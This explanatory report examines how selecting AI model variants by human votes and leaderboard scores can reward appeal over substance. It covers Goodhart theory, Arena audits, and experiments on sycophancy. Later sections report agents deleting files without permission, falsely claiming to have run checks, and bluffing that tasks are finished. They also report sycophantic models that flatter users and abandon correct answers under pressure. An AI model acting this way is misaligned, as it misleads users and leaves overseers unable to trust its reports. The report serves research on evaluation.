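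The winner's curse is a case of regressional Goodhart in which the noise is random variation in the votes. Appeal has the same effect when it is independent of substance, except that collecting more votes doesn't remove it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls it the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it, here by discounting high scores. But if every variant's score has the same expected noise, the discount leaves their order unchanged, so the developer gets a more accurate estimate of the winner but still releases the same model.

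That release is usually an improvement. Manheim and Garrabrant note that under unbiased, bell-shaped noise, candidates that score above a cutoff have more of the true goal on average than unselected ones. In the example with equal spreads, the best of five has above-average substance 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a random pick. When the spread of substance is only 0.3, the figure is still about 63 percent. So if score and substance are positively correlated and extreme errors are rare, weak selection improves substance on average, though by less than the gain in score.

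### When extreme errors are common

The argument for optimism depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has light tails if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a bell curve, and heavy tails if they remain fairly common, as with personal wealth.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether a higher score still indicates more of the goal among variants that already score well. When substance and appeal follow bell curves, it does, but the relationship weakens as scores rise. If the two have equal spreads, the correlation between score and substance is 0.71 among all variants, 0.42 among the top fifth and 0.30 among the top hundredth.

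If the error follows a power law, a very heavy-tailed distribution, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation between score and goal can become negative among top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart, because further optimization does harm. In weak Goodhart, it is merely useless. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest keeping at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping nearly half. Choosing the best of five is roughly like keeping the top fifth, which by this rule requires a correlation of about 0.98.

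Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related result for errors that are independent of true value. They considered choosing only candidates that score above a cutoff, then raising the cutoff indefinitely. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen candidates also rises without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and true value has much lighter ones, that average eventually falls back to the average for all candidates, because an extremely high score is then almost always due to one extremely large error.

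Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, which score answers during training. They had the language model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 answers and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. But these were scores for single answers, and errors could still be heavy-tailed across whole variants. For example, a new training recipe could produce a variant whose manner users love far more than that of any earlier model.

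Light tails are also not enough if errors depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all others are measured perfectly. Nearly all scores above 5 belong to middling candidates with lucky errors, because almost no candidate is that good. Raising the cutoff further still selects almost no candidates more than about one standard deviation above average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why strong optimization against reward models has lowered quality in experiments. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the mathematics to errors that depend on the goal.

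### When the relationship itself changes

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate extremal Goodhart with wind gauges. A gauge can predict wind damage well in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. Similarly, among ordinary variants of a chatbot, a warmer one may help people take in advice, but a variant much warmer than any of them might stop mentioning problems.

One choice among five is unlikely to get that far, but several rounds could. Suppose warmth w has a spread of 1 among each round's finalists, voters reward only warmth, and the benefit to users is w − w²/4, which is greatest at w = 2 and negative above 4. If each round's finalists scatter around the previous winner, warmth rises by about 1.16 per round. A model with the expected warmth would give a benefit of 0.82 after one round, 0.97 after two, 0.45 after three and −0.76 after four. The votes look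 equally encouraging each time. A developer who checked in the first round would find that votes and benefit agreed, and might not check again.

Users can change as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm whose recommendations altered the user's preferences. Even in this very basic setting, optimizing the measure could harm the goal. They argue that testing on fixed data misses this effect. A live A/B test includes real users, but a test of a week or two could easily end before their habits have changed.

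### A simulation over many generations

Eicher's *Evolution of Alignment and Values* (2026) simulates what happens when test scores determine which models have descendants. Each of the 300 models has 50 beliefs drawn from a pool of 3,000, where "belief" is Eicher's term for a piece of information that influences behavior. Each belief has a signal, which is how well it does on the test, and a true value, which is the good or harm it does in the world. Each test question activates a random tenth of the beliefs, and a model's score is roughly the average signal of its active beliefs.

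Models then reproduce for 100 generations, and in the basic version the offspring are exact copies. A model's chance of being copied is proportional to e^(β × score), so β sets the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 1.1 times as many copies when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as many when β is 15.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value negative. The label doesn't imply any intent to deceive. If signal and value follow bell curves centered on zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

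1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

With no correlation, the four combinations of positive and negative are equally common, so a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. The share falls to 17 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and 10 percent at 0.8, and reaches zero only when the test is perfect.

The final population depended heavily on the quality of the test, as measured by this correlation, and only slightly on the strength of selection, β. With a correlation of 0.5, the final average true value stayed between about 0.17 and 0.23 as β rose from 1 to 15. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner.

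The bit count helps explain this. If offspring are exact copies, 100 generations can only pick one of the 300 original models, which applies at most 8.2 bits however large β is. The trait-shift rule predicts the size of the gain. An average over 50 beliefs has a spread of 1/√50, or 0.14, and the selection intensity for the best of 300 is about 2.9. Multiplying these by the correlation of 0.5 gives an expected true value of about 0.20, half of what a perfect test would give.

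Eicher also tried a population of beliefs in three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average signal of 0.7 and an average value of 0.7, neutral ones had 0.2 and 0.1, and deceptive ones had 0.7 and −0.7. With the deceptive cluster set to 10% of the population, about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Eicher calls this increase troubling, but selection raised the share only slightly, if at all. The 32% counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, and the clusters overlap, so many beliefs from the neutral cluster qualify too. By the same measure, about 27% to 30% of all beliefs were already deceptive at the start, given the spreads in Eicher's settings.

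The results were more worrying with mutation, which occasionally replaced a model's belief with a random one from the pool and so added new variation for selection to act on. Under the strongest selection, the average test score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. But true value didn't improve with stronger selection. It was −0.06 under the weakest and −0.08 under the strongest. The test gave benign and deceptive beliefs the same average signal, so stronger selection mostly replaced neutral beliefs with a mixture of the two.

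When Eicher's simulated evaluators gradually became better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones, the deceptive share fell by 0.04, but test scores fell by 0.10. On its own, adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.06. Combining both changes with mutation and broader test coverage raised true value by 0.12 and cut the deceptive share by 0.09, without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test every partial combination, so it's unclear which parts were necessary.

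The simulation leaves out much of how developers work. They usually compare a few variants rather than 300, design new ones deliberately, and train them by gradient descent between rounds. In the simulation, beliefs don't interact, all evaluators judge alike, and no harm is serious enough to make a developer withdraw a model. Eicher also chose to place the clusters of harmful beliefs at the same average signal as good ones. This assumes that the test can't distinguish them, but real users can probably recognize some bad advice.

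## What audits of public leaderboards found

Developers rarely tell outsiders how many variants they compared before a release. Arena offers a partial view because its users can ask an unreleased variant who made it. Singh and colleagues used such answers in their audit, which combined records of about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena disputed many of their conclusions, partly because the two sides measured different things.

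### How the audit found private variants

Nearly all of the 2 million battles came from data that Arena had already published. To find private tests, Singh and colleagues also crawled about 5,800 live battles between January and March 2025. They recorded which models took part and how each one answered when asked about its identity. The anonymous label showed that a new variant was on the site, and the answer suggested which company had made it. Models sometimes name the wrong maker, which could have caused errors, but Arena didn't contest the counts in its reply.

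Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, all in March 2025, and Google had 10. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The true totals could be higher, since the crawl didn't cover Arena's other specialized leaderboards.

These 27 variants may not all have been candidates for the same release, because Meta was preparing more than one Llama 4 model. If they were split into groups of 13 and 14 for two releases, each choice would apply at most 3.8 bits of selection, instead of 4.8 for a single choice among all 27.

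Singh and colleagues also note how quickly the top-ranked model changed. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead a day later. They think Google must have been testing several variants at once, because developing a new model takes longer than a week. That seems likely, though Google's second model could also have been an ordinary successor that was nearly finished when the first one appeared on the leaderboard.

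Singh and colleagues disclose that they had a stake in the outcome. Several work at Cohere, which had entered five models on Arena since March 2024. They noticed that one of these, Aya Expanse, appeared in fewer battles than models from larger companies. They asked Arena about it in November 2024 and learned in those talks that some developers were privately testing several variants. As a competitor, Cohere has an interest in presenting this testing as unfair. That interest probably matters less for the counts than for the estimated size of the advantage, which depends on modeling choices.

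### How much a developer gains in the simulation

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants had an average Arena score of 1,200. They generated battles, fitted scores to them with the Bradley-Terry model, and recorded the best score as they increased the number of variants to 50.

In the second version of their paper, a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. The two figures can't both come from the same bell curve. The best of 10 draws is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The best of 20 is expected to be 1.87 above it, so a gain of 50 points requires only about 27. With that smaller spread, the expected gain from 10 variants would be about 41 points.

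The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the simulation. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, the original plot showed the expected maximum of draws from a bell curve and didn't use the Bradley-Terry model. The result depended entirely on the variance the researchers had picked. Singh and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract gives neither figure.

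The corrected simulation has a milder form of the same weakness, because someone still has to choose how much the variants differ. In another of their simulations, a developer with several variants overtakes a slightly better competitor that enters only one. If the two are close enough, this is certain to happen once the developer enters enough variants, but the simulation doesn't show how close real competitors are.

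### Two tests on the live site

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena twice under different labels, without telling Arena that the two were identical. One scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1,059 and 1,097 points, with nine models between them.

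Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points. If these are 95 percent margins, dividing them by 1.96 gives the standard errors. The standard error of the difference between two scores is then the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Pair | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap this large from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical versions (1,052 and 1,069) | 17 points | about 15 | about 27% |
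| Different versions (1,059 and 1,097) | 38 points | about 17 | about 3% |

The first gap is what one would expect from two identical models. A developer can still benefit from luck, because entering the same model twice and publishing the better score adds about 6 points on average. Many models have nearly the same score, so a small gap in points can span four places on the leaderboard. Arena has since begun to publish a rank spread for each model, the range of ranks that the margins of error allow.

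The second gap narrowly exceeds noise by the usual standard. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the highest and lowest that the versions obtained, which suggests they chose them partly because the gap was large. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than 38 points. If variants typically differ by 15 points, as in the earlier example of the winner's curse, the best estimate is about 23.

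Even 23 points would matter for selection. Both versions were finalists in Cohere's own tests, and Arena's voters preferred one. After such screening, users choose mainly on whatever it didn't measure. The experiment doesn't show whether the preferred version gave better answers or more appealing ones. It also compared only one pair, so it can't establish how much finalists usually differ.

### What else private tests provide

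A private test also gives the developer questions from real users. When Cohere increased its variants on Arena from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Developers that serve their models to Arena through their own systems see every prompt sent to those models, while those whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20 percent of the data.

Arena prompts from one month help to predict the next month's. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent came up again word for word in January. To measure how much training on such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model three times, with Arena data making up none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the training examples. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model's win rate against Meta's Llama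 3.1 8B was 23.5 percent without Arena data, 42.7 percent with the 30 percent mix and 49.9 percent with the 70 percent mix. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5 percent without Arena data to 64.4 and 65.9 percent with it.

Arena objects that this is not evidence about its own leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. The objection is partly right. Rankings on ArenaHard have a 98.6 percent correlation with those on Arena, but that figure comes from models that were not trained for this experiment, and the correlation could weaken for models that are. Arena (2026) also later reported that AI judges favor their own answers 70 percent more often than people do. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style questions. Any such gain comes from gradient training, so it would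 add to any gain from selection.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models hardly appeared in Arena battles anymore, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected 80 percent of closed models and 87.8 percent of those with downloadable weights. A retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was active. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, altered the final ranking. Developers compare their unreleased variants with public models, so unreliable scores for public models can distort those comparisons.

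### Arena's reply

Arena answered the audit point by point. Its main argument was about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants after 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7* explains that this figure comes from simulating 50 identical submissions, so the whole gain is luck.

That figure is about right for the case it describes. The best of 50 draws lies 2.25 standard deviations above the average, and the standard error after 3,000 evenly matched votes is about 6 points. Multiplying the two gives about 14 points. But Arena now requires only 1,000 votes for a private test, which raises the result to about 25 points. Cohere's entries had standard errors of 10 to 14 points, so they were closer to the 1,000-vote case than to Arena's 3,000-vote case.

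Arena is also right that the gain disappears as people vote on the released model, though this takes time if the site pools old and new votes. An 11-point gain from the first 3,000 votes shrinks to 5.5 points after 3,000 more votes, and to about one point after 27,000 more.

Arena says any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 1, 2024. Counting vision models, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues call the testing of multiple variants undisclosed. Arena's reply partly supports them, since Arena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that developers may do this. A policy that lets every developer enter variants also mainly benefits the companies that have many to enter.

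The two sides also disagreed about how much of the leaderboard's activity goes to open models. Arena complained that the audit put the share at 8.8 percent and said the true figure was 40.9 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. In the current version of the paper, these models receive 8.9 percent of the data and models with downloadable weights receive another 29.7 percent. The total, 38.6 percent, is close to Arena's figure.

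Arena also argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. *Feedback on Figure 7* says the audit mixes up two effects. One is luck in a finite number of votes, which vanishes as more votes come in. The other is real differences between the variants' scores, which the note doesn't treat as a problem.

This distinction explains much of the dispute. Singh and colleagues ask whether a published rank is fair to competitors who entered only one model, so they count any gain from testing many variants as a distortion. Arena counts only the gain due to luck, because it asks whether the published score is accurate. Answering these questions would not show whether the chosen variant serves users.

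New votes correct the winner's score, but they don't bring back the variants that the developer discarded. In the earlier example with 27 variants, more votes would remove the 11 points of the winner's lead that came from luck and confirm the other 25. Arena helped the developer choose well if voters preferred that variant for its better answers. But if they preferred it for its flattery, new voters with the same tastes will too, and its score will stay high.

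In their audit, Singh and colleagues propose that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant. This would make the leaderboard fairer, but developers could still release the voters' favorite. The audit also suggests a cap of, for example, three variants per developer at a time. If a developer could test only three variants instead of 27, the limit on selection would fall from 4.8 bits to 1.6, and the real gain in the example from 25 points to about 11. Developers could get around such a cap by testing in batches.

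### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, entered the Arena leaderboard in second place, or fifth with style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. But the version on Arena was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customized for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

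Luck can't plausibly explain a difference of 30 places. In Cohere's test, nine models fell within a gap of 38 points, so 30 places suggests a gap well beyond the 10 to 25 points that the winner's curse might add. Voters preferred the experimental version. Style control moved it down only three places, so the length and formatting of its answers probably account for only part of its appeal.

The case is weaker evidence of how well selection works. Meta had tested 27 private variants, but it had also customized this one, so most of its appeal to voters may have come from training rather than selection. The votes also didn't determine which variant people downloaded. Meta announced this variant's high rank, but developers who built products on the open model got a different one.

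Arena responded by tightening its rules. The version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* online in late October 2026 requires a developer that wants a score before the official release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The developer must release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

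Requiring companies to release the variant that earned their Arena score makes the leaderboard reflect released models more accurately, and gives voters more influence over the models people use. Before the change, a company could put a crowd-pleasing variant on Arena and release a more restrained one. The stricter rule benefits users if votes mostly reward substance, but otherwise it brings the voters' bias into released products.

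### Private testing in late 2026

Arena's October 2026 policy still allows private testing. Developers can withdraw a variant early and keep the results private, and the policy sets no maximum number of variants beyond "our system's constraints". But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and the site publishes the score. Arena has not adopted the limit on variants or the permanent publication that Singh and colleagues called for.

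Arena did act on inflated scores. In its reply to the audit, it promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The current policy covers any model that Arena first tested anonymously, but is less exact about the votes required. Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". The label is a warning to readers that luck may have raised the score, but it doesn't change which variant the developer chose.

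A stricter remedy would be to discard the votes from before the release. Arena did something similar in July 2026 when, according to its changelog, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. Discarding all the votes that influenced the choice immediately removes the winner's luck from the score, but the margin of error is larger until new votes come in.

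### Whether the paid service adds selection

In September 2025 LMArena, as the company was then called, began selling a service called AI Evaluations, while keeping its public leaderboard free. The service offered AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how LMArena's users judged their models, with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. The company promised to evaluate all models, including those "awaiting release", by the same method.

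*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, more than three times the December figure. Customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, adds that AI companies pay according to the number of battles.

Collecting more votes on the same variants makes the choice among them more accurate, which matters most when the variants are close, but it doesn't raise the limit on what selection can gain. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of only 5 points, going from about 1,200 votes each to 10,000 raises the real gain from about 4 points to 8. This would take 270,000 votes in all, about an eighth of the 2 million that the site was collecting per month in September 2025.

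The service could also lead developers to test more often. Before it had settled on a business model, LMArena said that AI companies wanted evaluations to "speed up model development". A developer that gets results by a guaranteed date can plan several rounds of selection while developing a single model. The revenue figures don't show whether customers do this. Some may only want to know where a finished model is weak, and others are businesses choosing among models already on the market.

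In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which its *Product Changelog* (2026) describes as ranking models with reward models based on millions of user preferences. Arena uses it to score a model while human votes are still coming in. If developers could run such a test on every checkpoint, they might compare 1,000 variants instead of 27, which would raise the limit from 4.8 bits to about 10. They would then be selecting for predicted votes, and the variant they chose could score better with the reward model than with users, as Meta's version 12 did.

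Arena probably has a business interest in more testing, since it earns more when customers buy more battles. It also has a strong interest in protecting the leaderboard's reputation, because a ranking that companies could easily inflate would be worth less to all of them.

### The index of agent misbehavior

On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on what Arena calls unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, rather than on whether people like them. The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own tasks. Arena found that newer generations did better, but that even leading models still deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

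Arena's older agent ranking can reward impression management, such as an agent claiming to have finished a task when part of it is undone. Arena noticed that agents sometimes do this and calls it bluffing. The site assigns agents to users at random and evaluates the sessions. In the method Arena published at the ranking's launch in June 2026, three of the five measures relied on users' reactions: whether they marked the task as a success, whether they praised the result more than they complained, and whether they accepted the agent's corrections. A user who doesn't notice the bluff may well press the approval button. Arena's new index is meant to count the same session against the agent.

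The choice of score can change which model wins. On November 22, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which is based on agent sessions, by 107 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon was seventh. On that day's text leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon was first and Fable 5.2 was eighth. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol among the highest scorers on the alignment ranking in October, but the model's best version ranked 13th on the coding index in November.

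The new alignment index can change which variants are selected only if developers use it when they choose. Arena lists alignment separately from its coding index, which combines task completion, praise and complaints, response to corrections, and reliability with command-line tools, so a company can lead the coding ranking without doing well on alignment.

Suppose that among five finalists, bluffing has a correlation of 0.3 with the approval score and −0.6 with the alignment score, and that the two scores are independent and equally spread. Choosing by approval alone raises bluffing by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, while weighting both scores equally lowers it by 0.25. Bluffing falls on average whenever alignment has more than half the weight of approval. These correlations are invented, but they show that a company could stop selecting for bluffs without ignoring its users.

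The index wouldn't correct every bias in the votes. It covers agents that carry out tasks, so a chatbot that praises a bad business plan without claiming to have checked anything could do well on all three measures. To address factual errors, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as preference. But calling a weak plan promising is often a judgment rather than a false statement, and neither ranking is designed to detect it.

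The index also can't penalize undetected misbehavior, so a variant that makes convincing false claims may score better than one that makes clumsy ones.

Small differences between finalists would be hard to measure. The 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model. If an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of sessions, the estimate of its rate has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, and the estimated difference between two such agents has a standard error of about 0.24 points. A developer could reliably distinguish a rate of 1 percent from 2 percent, but not from 1.2 percent.

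## What people reward: vote data and experiments

The audits show how many variants some developers tested, but not why voters preferred one to another. To find out why, researchers have used vote data to check which features of an answer predict a win. They have also run experiments that randomly assign people to a sycophantic model or a more candid one, then measure what people think of the model and how it affects their judgment.

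### Length and formatting

A long answer with headings and bullet points can look more thorough than a short one that is just as useful. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how style control corrects for this. The method adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the odds of a win depend on how the answers look as well as on which models wrote them:

ln(odds that A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + c × (style difference)

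The odds are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. A computer estimates the strengths and the coefficient c together from the votes. If long answers win more often than their models' strengths explain, c is positive for length, and a wordy model's strength excludes the advantage it gets from length.

LMSYS used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A 520-token answer therefore counts as only slightly longer than a 500-token one (20/1,020, or 0.02), while a 40-token answer counts as much longer than a 20-token one (20/60, or 0.33).

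After normalizing the features to make them comparable, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in length wins about 56 percent of the time when the two models are equally strong. That is equivalent to about 43 Arena points, compared with about 5 for the same advantage in lists.

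A variant only a third of a standard deviation longer would gain about 14 points. In the earlier example, a developer gained about as much by choosing the best of five variants.

The correction moved some models a long way, both on all prompts and on a subset of hard ones:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
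| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two models that fell in this table were small and cheap, and had ranked alongside much larger models. But the leader kept its place, so style doesn't fully explain the rankings.

### What style control misses

The coefficients depend on which features the analysis includes. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers probably contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length.

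Length can get undeserved credit in the same way. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make its answer both longer and better. Style control would then remove credit for some real quality along with the padding. The fair credit for votes associated with length is probably somewhere between the full amount in the ordinary score and none in the controlled score. LMSYS hoped to investigate this with randomized trials. Such a trial could show some voters a padded version of an answer and others the original.

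Style control also can't correct for features it doesn't measure. In the café example, the reply that praises the budget and the reply that points out the missing wages could be equally long and unformatted. If voters prefer the praise, the analysis counts that preference as part of the flattering model's strength. The same happens if voters prefer a reply that falsely claims to have checked its figures.

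### Tone

By early 2025, newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues examined whether emotional expressiveness won votes. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added the tones and emoji counts to the style terms.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. These raw figures overstate the importance of tone because they don't correct for length or for which models wrote the answers. With those corrections, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect of their own, with a coefficient of −0.004.

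When Chen and colleagues stopped controlling for length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042. Cheerful answers therefore seem to succeed partly because they are longer or more heavily formatted. Correcting for tone lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of the more subdued Claude 3.7.

Tone is hard to separate from correctness. In one example LMArena published with the analysis, a reply to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has complains about the wording and then answers seven, when the right answer is one. The classifier labeled the reply negative, but a voter might reject it because the answer is wrong. Another reply correctly explains that nobody has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also calls the question nonsense, and the classifier labeled it very negative.

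A cheerful tone also differs from sycophancy. To test whether voters reward sycophancy, researchers need to know what the user believed and whether the answer was right.

### Agreement and factual errors

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that human preference data can favor answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

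To test a related weakness, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance*. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The study is early, and today's models make fewer blatant errors. But the errors that remain may be harder for voters to spot, so it's unclear whether the problem has become smaller.

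These results show which answer people prefer, but not how reading it affects them. Randomized experiments can measure both, because the people who get the sycophantic model are otherwise similar to those who don't.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the writer's behavior. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in eight rounds of live chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

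Everyone then gave ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed the answers:

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
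| Real conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

The harm is clearest in the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged the writer wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologize for. But in both settings, a developer choosing by perceived quality or willingness to return would have picked the sycophantic version.

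The comparison may exaggerate how much people like sycophancy. The alternative was a model whose replies expressed disapproval of what they had done, so part of the difference could be that people dislike criticism. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, some with a version that questioned those views, and some with the ordinary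 model. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, people preferred the validating chatbots and chose to talk to them over the disagreeable ones. The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones did the opposite. People also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

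The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts from its validation. Some versions presented facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. People's attitudes changed mainly because of the one-sided facts, but validation made the conversation enjoyable.

A developer that chooses the variant users enjoy most selects directly for validation. One-sided facts increase only if the variants that validate more also tend to leave out more counterarguments. The developer could therefore look for a variant that is warm but presents both sides, and might lose little in the ratings by choosing it.

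Standard, unprompted models seem to have had little effect on people's political attitudes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that experiments found no such effect. The risk to attitudes depends on how closely a released variant resembles the versions that researchers built to be sycophantic.

### A choice that includes a neutral model

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to a vote among model versions in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. Participants then chose which version they would most like to continue with.

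In total, 273 people (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic version. The published test statistic implies that about 125 and 102 chose the other two. The sycophantic version beat a neutral model as well as a critical one, so dislike of criticism can't be the whole explanation.

People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated a sycophantic model well above a neutral one for emotional support and for recognizing their strengths, but rated the two about equally for practical information.

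This choice is arguably sensible. Feeling understood matters to a person in distress, and a fully informed user might still want it. The choice becomes a problem when a developer treats it as evidence of better advice.

### When extra flattery stops helping

The experiments so far compare a sycophantic model with one that is neutral or disagrees. Developers usually choose among variants closer to an ordinary chatbot, which already agrees with its users a lot.

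Naveed and Fain measured how often GPT-5.4-mini gave the answer that matched the user's stated view. With no special instructions, it did so about 72 percent of the time on a set of questions about language research, where 50 percent would be neutral. They also wrote instructions for an objective version, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one.

All four versions were about equally accurate on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82 percent of its answers correct, the default with 60 percent, the mildly sycophantic version with 45 percent and the strongly sycophantic version with 9 percent.

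Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default. People also trusted the objective version less than the default and found it less respectful. But neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the default.

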